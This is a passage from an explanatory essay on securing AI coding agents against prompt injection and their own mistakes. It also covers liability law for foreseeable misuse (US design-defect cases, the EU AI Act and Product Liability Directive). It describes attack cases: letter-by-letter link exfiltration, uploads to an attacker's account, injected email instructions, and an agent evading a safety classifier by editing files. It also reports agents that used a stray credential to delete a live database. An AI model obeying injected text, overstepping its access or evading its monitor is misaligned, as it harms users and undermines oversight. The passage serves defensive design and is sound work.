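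Property C covers more than Willison's third ability. Suppose an agent reads strangers' bug reports and can delete a live database, but can't send data anywhere. Nobody can steal data through it, since it lacks the full trifecta. But it still has all of Meta's properties, and a stranger could use it to delete the database.

Neither idea would have prevented the accident at PocketOS, since nobody has reported that a stranger's text played any part in it. The agent could access and change a live system, which the Rule of Two allows. Meta's own example of an agent that satisfies the rule is an internal coding agent with the same two abilities. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, so a company has to deal with those separately.

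### Six designs for agents that read strangers' text

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they describe six patterns for building more limited agents.

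| Pattern | How it works | What a malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change what an email says, but not add a tool call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly included, for example as an invoice |
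| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Change the information that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then handles the outside text | Change the content that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence earlier steps, such as which database search the system runs |

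Context minimisation is for cases where the user may be the attacker. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the request, so the added text never reaches the model that writes the quote.

An action selector could be a customer-service bot that can only show customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password and payment settings. Like the hot dog classifier, it can do very little. The other patterns let an agent do more, but malicious text can then influence more too.

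### One email task in CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which follows the code-then-execute pattern. According to *AgentGuardian* (2026), CaMeL separates a trusted series of steps from untrusted material and tracks where data came from. Its interpreter, the program that runs the agent's code, controls which steps run and where data may go (*SecureClaw*, 2026).

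Suppose the owner of a mailbox types "Send Ana the contract she asks for in her latest email". A system of this kind would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the owner's sentence and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds Ana's latest email, asks another model which file she wants, fetches the file and sends it to her address in the address book.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its text as untrusted.
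3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the name of a file. The interpreter stores the name without showing it to the planning model.
4. The interpreter fetches the file and notes who is allowed to see it.
5. Before sending the file, the interpreter checks that Ana is one of those people. If she isn't, it stops or asks the owner.

Suppose a thief has taken over Ana's account and added an instruction to the email for the assistant to forward the last ten messages to another address. The second model may try to obey, but it has no tool for forwarding messages, and no step in the program forwards them.

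A more careful thief could ask for the payroll file. The second model would return "payroll" and the interpreter would fetch it. The access rules then determine whether the file goes out. If the company lets every employee see every file, the check will approve the payroll file too, so someone still has to write good rules.

The design also can't handle some requests. If the owner types "Do whatever Ana asks", the planning model can't write the steps, because they depend on an email it isn't allowed to read. Basing the steps on the email would restore the danger. A coding agent has this problem constantly, since each error message helps determine its next command.

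AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, measures both how many attacks succeed against a defended agent and how many tasks the agent still completes. *Bounded Agents* (2026) used it to test another design that restricts an agent's actions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the restrictions reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points, even though the test simulated a person who approved some of the blocked actions. *SecureClaw* also reports some loss of useful work and suggests that finer permissions could recover part of it. An agent that does open-ended programming would probably lose more useful work than one that books meetings.

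### Gaps in a restriction

A restriction can fail if its designer leaves a gap. Willison describes one in Claude's chat service, which can read web pages. To stop Claude from sending private data in a web address, Anthropic let it open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a message telling Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The links Claude opened revealed the name, and Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the chat service from following such links.

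Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, had a list of websites to which it could send data, including Anthropic's own. The security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could make the agent upload files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's site.

A designer can close these gaps for good, unlike the occasional failures of a language model. Until a gap is closed, an attacker who knows about it can use it every time. A designer can only estimate the chance that no gap remains, as with Littlewood and Rushby's "perfect" components.

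Two common defences against prompt injection are telling the model to be cautious and writing a list by hand of what it may do. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that both "fail silently", so a company may not learn about a gap until someone has exploited it.

### What a measured rate shows

A company that lets an agent keep all of these abilities needs to know how often attacks succeed. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested several agents for Anthropic with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

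Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when another model reviewed their actions. Without this review, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review and 19.03% without it. The test used Trajectory Labs' own connection to a web browser, so it left out safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

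By the rule for clean test runs, no successes in 720 attempts supports an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. But this assumes the attempts are independent, and ten repeats of one scenario may all fail for the same reason. If we count only the 72 scenarios, the bound rises to about 4%.

The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A real attacker could study the newer agents and keep revising an attack until it worked. Researchers who adapt their attacks this way have defeated many published defences, and *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) cites a 2025 paper about such attacks.

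Even a 1% success rate gives an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 independent attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. Sending 300 emails costs almost nothing. An average can also combine attacks that the agent resists in every trial, where repetition won't help, with an attack that works in every trial but makes up only 1% of the test. An attacker who finds the one that works can use it against every owner of the agent.

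Willison calls blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security, though a 1% failure rate may still be acceptable where attacks are rare and losses are small.

### People who approve nearly every request

Many designs use human approval as a backup, which relies on the person actually checking. The Rule of Two requires supervision for an agent with all three properties, and CaMeL's interpreter can ask the owner about a doubtful recipient.

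Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's August 2026 article gives a figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97% of them.

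An experiment gives better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, at one point in each session, replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than a programmer with months of work at stake. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

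People seem to review some requests more closely than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some users probably reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that one readable request may get more attention than dozens of technical ones. An owner could therefore require approval only for rare and serious actions, such as deleting a live database.

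### A classifier in place of the user

OECD's *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans since 14 August.

Auto mode always lets the agent read and search files. It also allows edits within the current project, because the user can usually undo them. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, go to the classifier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons at greater length before making a final decision.

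The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't influence the classifier, and removes the text the agent has read so a malicious web page can't influence it directly. Separate software scans that text and adds a warning if it finds a likely prompt injection. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system prompts the user for instructions.

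Anthropic measured both missed dangers and false alarms:

| Test set | What the rate measures | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions in employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

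If an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions a day, the quick check alone would block about 85 of them. The longer check reduces this to about four, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic could have accepted more interruptions to catch more of the dangerous actions.

The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not have meant to let it overwrite the change's history. This is the same difficulty as deciding which of an agent's steps belong to its intended use.

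The miss rate varied widely between tests. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In a test by Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, the rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* (Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing) reports a miss rate of 81% across 128 scenarios in which the user's permission was ambiguous. In some, the agent got around the classifier by editing project files, which auto mode allows without review. The test concentrated on hard cases, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work, but it suggests that the classifier is weakest when users give vague instructions.

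Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users often choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but he doubts that it can stop every injection. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, using a program that also steals the user's data. The command looks like part of what the user requested, so a classifier is unlikely to block it. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

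### Limited credentials or a separate machine

Claude Code has a setting called "dangerously skip permissions" that lets the agent act without asking for approval. In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, Fisher says he worries less about engineers who use this setting than about those who don't. He points out that companies don't read every script an employee writes. They give the employee an account, and each service checks what that account is allowed to do. He would treat agents the same way. He suspects that someone who insists on approving each action has credentials on the machine that the agent shouldn't have, and will eventually approve the wrong command.

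An account check doesn't show whether the owner wanted a particular action, though Fisher is right that it doesn't become less reliable at the end of a long day. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may allow access without establishing which actions someone has authorised. For example, an agent may need permission to edit customer records so that it can correct addresses, but the same permission lets it put the wrong address in every record.

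His approach also requires that the agent can't find stronger credentials elsewhere. PocketOS's agent found one in an unrelated file, and an engineer's laptop may contain many. *Agentics*, an essay by a developer who sells cloud services for agents, argues that coding agents on people's own computers are inherently unsafe because they need to read and write files to do their work, and a computer's files often include passwords and private documents.

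The essay recommends running each agent on a temporary cloud machine with nothing valuable on it. The real passwords stay elsewhere. When the agent contacts an approved service, a separate program adds the password to the request, so the agent never has it.

Fisher and the essay disagree less than their titles suggest, because both rely on limiting access instead of approving each command. Fisher's method can work on a laptop if the owner has removed or locked away every powerful credential. This is easier on a temporary machine, since the owner starts with an empty computer and adds what the agent needs. But a temporary machine doesn't protect the services that the agent can reach from it. If the program that adds passwords approves a request to delete a database, the database will be deleted wherever the agent runs.

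### Which safeguards come first

People call almost all of these measures "guardrails". University of York's *New white paper* (2024), an announcement of a paper on the subject, raises the possibility that this idea is too simple and suggests that safety engineering could offer more specific ways to control risk. Engineers usually try to eliminate a hazard first and rely on instructions last, which gives a rough ranking of the measures.

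Keeping live credentials and private data away from the agent comes first, because the agent then can't misuse them. Next come changes that make a loss smaller or less likely, such as a delay before deletion or a model that resists prompt injections better. A classifier ranks third and is like a device that stops a press when a hand gets too close. An approval request, which warns the user, ranks fourth, and a written rule telling the model never to delete anything ranks last.

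The ranking is of kinds of safeguard, so a particular safeguard may work better or worse than its rank. Asking a person to approve one clearly described deletion a month could be more useful than a bad classifier. Using several layers helps only if they fail for different reasons. Removing outside text from the classifier's input helps with this, because an injection that fools the agent then can't reach the classifier. Willison's malicious package could still get past both the agent and the classifier, because downloading it might look like a normal step.

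### One coding agent designed twice

Suppose a company sells concert tickets online. Its coding agent runs on an engineer's laptop, reads customers' bug reports, searches the web, changes the website's code and has access to the live booking database. The agent has all three abilities in the trifecta, and it can also delete the bookings.

The company removes the dangerous options by moving the agent to a temporary cloud machine. The machine has the website's code and invented bookings for testing, but no live data or live credentials. The agent can't browse the web, but it can read technical documents the company has copied to the machine. It can propose changes to the code, and an engineer decides whether to put them on the live site.

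Anthropic already sells part of this arrangement. Its cloud sessions run on isolated machines with limited network access, and the credential for GitHub, a service where programmers store code, is kept outside the machine. A separate program adds the credential to the agent's requests and rejects attempts to delete a branch, which is a parallel version of the code. GitHub's rules determine which other changes the agent can make to branches, but if the connected account can bypass those rules, so can the agent.

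In the measured design, the company leaves the agent on the laptop with its current access. It adds a classifier and a scanner for injections, and records how often they miss a dangerous action.

| Task or event | Agent without live access | Agent with live access and a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug and running tests | Possible | Possible |
| Looking up an unfamiliar error | Possible only in the copied documents | Possible anywhere on the web |
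| Studying a fault that appears only in real bookings | Impossible unless someone makes a realistic copy | Possible |
| Restarting the site at three in the morning | Impossible | Possible |
| A bug report tells the agent to send out customer data | The agent has no customer data to send | The data gets out if the model obeys and the classifier misses the action |
| The agent deletes a database by mistake | Only invented bookings disappear | Live bookings disappear if the classifier misses the command |

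Suppose the agent with live access takes 1,000 actions a day, and one in 10,000 would seriously damage the live system. It would then attempt such an action about once every ten days. If the classifier missed 17% of these, one would get through about every two months. If a person reviewed the actions instead and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, one would get through about every twelve days. Auto mode does much better than this person, but the company would still have about six serious accidents a year. The company could reduce the damage with backups and a delay before deletion.

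Removing live access prevents these accidents, but the agent can still cause harm through the code it writes. A malicious bug report might persuade it to add a few lines that send customers' card numbers to a stranger. The agent can't access those numbers, but the live website can, and the new code would run there once an engineer accepted it. So the company is relying on human approval again. The engineer reviews one proposed change at a time instead of hundreds of commands, which is probably easier to do carefully, but a busy engineer can miss a few harmful lines.

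The company could restore some of the abilities the agent has lost by giving it error records with customers' names and card numbers removed, and a command that can only restart the website. The agent could then deal with many failures at night without being able to read or delete a booking. It might sometimes restart the site when nothing was wrong. The company could measure how often this happened and decide whether it could tolerate a few minutes without ticket sales.

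## How law and developers' rules treat foreseeable misuse

The ticket company can decide how many needless restarts to tolerate. But if its agent leaks customers' card numbers or deletes someone else's files, a court or regulator may review how much of that harm the company chose to tolerate. American and European law generally takes into account every use that a supplier could reasonably have foreseen, including mistakes and some misuse. This is the third of the four readings of "possible". The law rarely sets the limit on harm at zero, though, because the outcome also depends on whether a safer design was reasonable.

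### Whether a car must be safe to crash

Roy Evans was driving a Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit its left side. The wagon's X-shaped frame had no side rails, and the side collapsed onto him and killed him. His widow argued that General Motors should have foreseen such collisions and fitted rails.

In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the plaintiff. It held that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, even if the manufacturer can foresee them. Adopting a comparison from General Motors, the judges reasoned that the company also knew people sometimes drive into water but had no duty to equip its cars with pontoons. One judge dissented, citing more than 45,000 road deaths a year. He thought manufacturers owed buyers reasonable protection against accidents that they could expect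 and that a careful driver could not avoid.

The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, took the dissenter's side in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen's Chevrolet Corvair had collided head-on with another vehicle, and the impact drove the steering mechanism back into his head. He claimed that the design made his injuries worse, not that it caused the crash. The court cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone. It reasoned that a manufacturer who knows this can't claim that its cars are not meant for collisions. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the steering was defective.

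The Eighth Circuit also said that manufacturers need not build a car that is accident-proof or "even one that floats on water". Collisions and cars ending up in lakes are both foreseeable, so foreseeability alone can't explain why manufacturers must prepare only for collisions. But collisions are far more common, and a stronger steering column costs less and interferes less with driving than pontoons would. The duty of "reasonable care" therefore depends on rough estimates of how likely an accident is and how great a burden it would be to protect against it.

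Most American courts followed *Larsen*. In the Seventh Circuit's *Huff v. White Motor Corp.* (1977), a truck hit an overpass support, its fuel tank ruptured, and the driver died of his burns. The court acknowledged that its rule in *Evans* had become "a distinct minority" and overruled it.

Courts have found it harder to decide whether a designer must also guard against reckless people. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), the Seventh Circuit rejected a claim by a man injured by a speeding driver. He argued that the manufacturer should have designed and sold its cars with such drivers in mind, but he did not allege that any defect had kept this driver from slowing down. The ruling relied on *Evans*, and *Huff* weakened it by overruling that case.

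Georgia's highest court reached a different result in a software case, *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022). Snapchat had a filter that printed the user's speed on a photo. According to the lawsuit, a driver was using the filter at over 100 miles per hour when she hit another car. The court held that a designer's duty can extend to a foreseeable risk even if the harm comes from someone else's deliberate misuse. It let the case continue but did not decide whether the filter was defective.

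### Good whiskey and a badly matched tyre

American judges often rely on the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. Under comment i of the second Restatement of Torts (1965), a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. A kitchen knife does not meet this test, because everybody knows that it cuts. The comment, which the U.S. District Court, M.D. Pennsylvania, quoted in *Hon v. Stroh Brewery Co* (1987), explains that good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes some people drunk. Whiskey that contains a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a toxic by-product of distilling, may be unreasonably dangerous.

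The Texas Legislature took the comment's examples, added oysters, and wrote them into a statute that protects the makers of familiar products people consume.

A test based on buyers' expectations suits AI agents less well. Many buyers have no clear idea what an agent might do with a password it finds. Expectations can also change. If agents kept deleting files, buyers would come to expect it, and the same agent could stop being "unreasonably dangerous" without any improvement in its design.

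The third Restatement, published in 1998, instead defines a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". Whiskey still isn't defective under this test, because nobody can make whiskey that doesn't intoxicate people. Texas law likewise requires anyone alleging a design defect to prove that a safer alternative existed.

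The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) shows how this test applies when a user ignores a warning. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. A red and yellow label on the tyre, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, warned against combining these sizes and against leaning over the tyre. Martinez did both, but he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he thought the sizes matched, and his employer had not given him a working mounting machine.

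An expert testified that the tyre broke at a splice in the bead, the steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim. A bead wound by computer from a single strand has no splice. Competitors began using such beads in light-truck tyres in 1977, and Goodrich adopted one in 1991, a year after it made Martinez's tyre. Goodrich had known about the danger since at least 1976, when its own testing department blew up a mismatched tyre to produce evidence for lawsuits.

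Goodrich relied on another comment in the older Restatement, under which a seller may assume that people will follow a warning, and a product is not defective if it is safe when they do. The court rejected this view and upheld the jury's finding that the tyre was defective. It quoted the newer Restatement's example of a worker who loses his balance on a moving garbage truck and catches his foot in the machinery. A sign telling him to keep his feet away can't prevent a fall, but a guard might protect him.

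The dissenting judges complained that any product would now be defective if someone could make it safer without making it much less useful. The majority denied this. Juries may still consider warnings, and a claimant has to show that

safety benefits of the alternative design > its costs,

where costs include lost usefulness and any new dangers. This is less demanding than British workplace law. A British employer should probably fit the guard from the earlier example, which costs £100,000 and prevents harm worth £72,000. Under the Texas test, a machine without the guard would not be defective for that reason.

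### Foreseeable misuse in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Under this definition, the provider of an AI system must consider what other programs might do with it, as well as the human behaviour that mainly concerns the designer of a power press.

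The provider states the intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the law counted only that purpose, a provider could escape responsibility by describing a very careful user, as the press manufacturer does when its manual tells operators to keep their hands out. Counting foreseeable misuse makes this much harder.

The EU AI Act's risk-management duty applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or control access to education. Providers must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then evaluate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible. They must also add controls, where appropriate, for risks they can't eliminate, and inform and, if necessary, train the organisations that use the system.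 Design comes before training, as in the US military's order of precedence. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical threshold.

These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys. The original start dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them.

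### Liability for defective software

The AI Act sets out what providers must do before an accident, and the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation afterwards. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that the directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it counts lost or corrupted data as damage.

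Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account. The directive's preamble says this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine user stops concentrating. It adds that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. So if a worker loses a finger through a moment's carelessness, the manufacturer can't defend the machine merely by pointing to that carelessness or to a warning sign.

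Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the product is a language model that nobody fully understands. Freeman and colleagues describe several rules that help claimants. A court may presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. It may also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

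Most countries that have published or adopted laws under the directive keep a defence for manufacturers who could not have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's draft does not. A developer might use this defence if its model failed in an entirely new way, but would struggle to argue in 2027 that nobody knew about prompt injection or agents that delete the wrong files.

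The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction changed the date from 9 December in the original text, and Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* also gives 8 December. Developers update agents every few weeks, so courts may have to decide when an updated agent counts as a new product.

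Each of the 27 member states must transpose the directive, meaning write it into national law, by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith gave this count with less than four months to go:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Transposed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
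| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

People generally can't sue a private company on the basis of a directive alone. If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person there may have to rely on the older national law in the meantime.

### When a coding agent deletes a customer's data

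If a coding agent in the EU deleted a small company's live database, as happened at PocketOS in the United States, the AI Act's risk-management duty would probably not apply, because ordinary programming is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models concern large-scale risks to society, not the loss of one customer's database.

The Product Liability Directive would not help the company either. Only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The company would have to rely on its contract or show that someone was negligent.

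A private person is in a better position. If she asks the same agent to remove duplicate photos from her computer and it deletes the only copies of her family pictures, she could argue that this was an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. The developer might reply that she approved the deletion or kept no backup, and a court can reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault. A stranger's hidden instruction that caused the deletion would not reduce the developer's liability for a defective product. She might still receive little, because family photos have almost no market price and the directive leaves compensation for distress to national law.

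In the United States, PocketOS could make a strong argument about design. Railway, its cloud provider, already delayed deletions made through its website, so a safer alternative for commands sent by programs was clearly possible. Another customer had lost data the same way earlier that month, so it is hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Soon after the accident, Railway, like the tyre company, adopted the safer design that would have prevented it.

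A claim over missing bookings could be difficult under the Texas statute on design defects, which covers personal injury, property damage and death. A court might not accept that missing bookings are damaged property, and American courts usually expect a business that has lost only money to sue under its contract.

### Making users responsible for checking commands

For business customers, a lot depends on the supplier's terms. Anthropic tells Claude Code users in its security documentation that they are "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". In its 2024 consumer terms, OpenAI similarly told users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using it.

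Such a sentence can warn users or make them bear the cost of an accident. It is a weak warning because it doesn't explain which commands are dangerous, whereas the tyre label at least named the wrong rim size and described the explosion. On the same page, Anthropic also describes design measures, such as confining the agent's edits to the project folder unless the user allows more, and a "sandbox" that limits which files and websites its commands can reach. It admits that no system is completely immune to attack.

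A limit on damages shifts the cost more clearly. OpenAI's 2024 terms capped its liability at $100 or the customer's payments over the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, however much damage the agent did. Manufacturers can't use a contract to limit their liability to injured people under the EU directive, so in Europe such caps mainly affect business customers and losses the directive doesn't cover.

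Whether it is fair to hold users responsible depends on what they can check. In the experiment with paid testers, few refused a clearly dangerous command. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode automatically approves some file commands inside the project folder, including "rm", which deletes files. In auto mode, now the default for many customers, a classifier approves most commands before the user sees them. Users cannot meet a duty to review commands "before approval" when those commands are approved automatically.

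A customer can reasonably take responsibility for deciding whether an agent should have access to a live database, because it is a single decision and the customer knows what the data are worth. Spotting one harmful command among fifty routine ones is much harder, and the developer can do more to make it unnecessary. Amazon's statement that "user error" caused the outage involving its agent Kiro also raises the question of how to divide responsibility between user and developer, because Amazon had designed the access controls that the user got wrong.

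A court that followed the Texas Supreme Court would treat Anthropic's sentence as one factor among several. It would also ask whether a reasonable change to the product could have prevented the loss.

### When OpenAI "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability

AI developers have also written rules for themselves, many of which set capability thresholds, or levels of ability at which a company promises to take extra precautions. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

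On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. This is close to a possibility standard, because OpenAI did not have to show that Astra had the ability or that anyone was likely to use it for an attack. The caution makes sense because, although one successful attack proves that a model has the ability, a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave poor instructions or stopped too early.

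Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" would cover nearly every capable model, since no finite set of tests excludes every method. Someone has to decide how much testing is enough, which requires judging probability.

In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and released it with restrictions. The public version refuses requests for advanced help with hacking, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber abilities. A strict possibility standard would have forbidden the release, because the model could fail to refuse a request or a tester could lose a password. OpenAI must have judged that the restrictions made serious harm unlikely enough to justify the benefits.

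It is reasonable to use the two standards in this order, just as it is reasonable for a team to estimate probabilities after an STPA analysis. But the second step needs a limit on the remaining risk, and OpenAI's framework doesn't specify one. Its test is only whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West object in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies have taken this decision for themselves. The paper is mainly about military AI, but much of its criticism concerns the companies' general safety frameworks.

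They compare these frameworks with early work on nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim for far fewer. His upper limit equals the 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death that British regulators later set as the limit for the public. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and let society decide which to accept.

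According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies both set the safety limit and argue that they have met it. The companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or giving a probability. They also change the meaning of established terms. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The limit is set first, as when regulators chose one failure in a billion flight hours and left manufacturers to show that they met it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses the safety case to set the limit, which lets a company choose what it will be judged against.

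They endorse the ISO/IEC definition of safety as freedom from intolerable risk, not from all risk, and they want elected representatives and regulators to decide what is tolerable. They also reject the idea that an AI system is safe enough if it does no worse than an average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

The criticism of who sets the limit is persuasive. A company that earns money from releasing a model has a reason to find the remaining risk acceptable, and the people an attack would harm have no say in the decision. The demand for numbers is harder to meet, because nobody has good data on how often someone will use a new model to attack a hospital, and Khlaaf's own 2023 proposal did not solve how to estimate likelihood. A regulator could instead adopt a rule like the one for airliners, under which no single failure, such as one stolen password, may give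 the public access to a model's most dangerous abilities.

### Misuse that no developer can prevent

Restrictions on one model also do little if an attacker can use another. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who edited the current version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, makes this argument in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), a draft guide for lawmakers. Rescorla considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. Safeguards on models that companies run on their own servers are only modestly effective, and attackers keep finding ways around them. Skilled users can also download open models and run or retrain them without restrictions.

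Training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but modifying a finished one is fairly cheap. Rescorla reports that the best Chinese models, many of them open, have historically trailed the best closed models by six months to a year, and that some recent Chinese models compete with the best closed ones on certain tasks. He therefore advises governments to focus on the effects of misuse. To limit disinformation, for example, they could improve how publishers prove where genuine material came from.

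Restrictions are still useful if his argument is right. If an open model will match a closed one's hacking ability in nine months, restricting the closed one gives software companies about nine months to find and repair flaws. Restrictions also stop people who lack the skill or patience to get around them. But a threshold that binds only one company can't permanently exclude a dangerous use.

The availability of other models affects what we can reasonably call a defect. Under the American test, an alternative design has to reduce the risk. A developer could therefore argue that refusing a request prevents little harm if a free model would answer it, although this defence would weaken if every developer relied on the others' carelessness.

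The situation is different for an agent's own mistakes and for prompt injection, because the agent's owner and developer control what it can reach. Rescorla says nobody knows how to secure such agents completely, and that their behaviour becomes untrustworthy whenever they read text from outsiders. He thinks the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. For example, a hospital can keep its agent away from the only copy of its patient records, even though it can't stop a criminal from downloading an open model.
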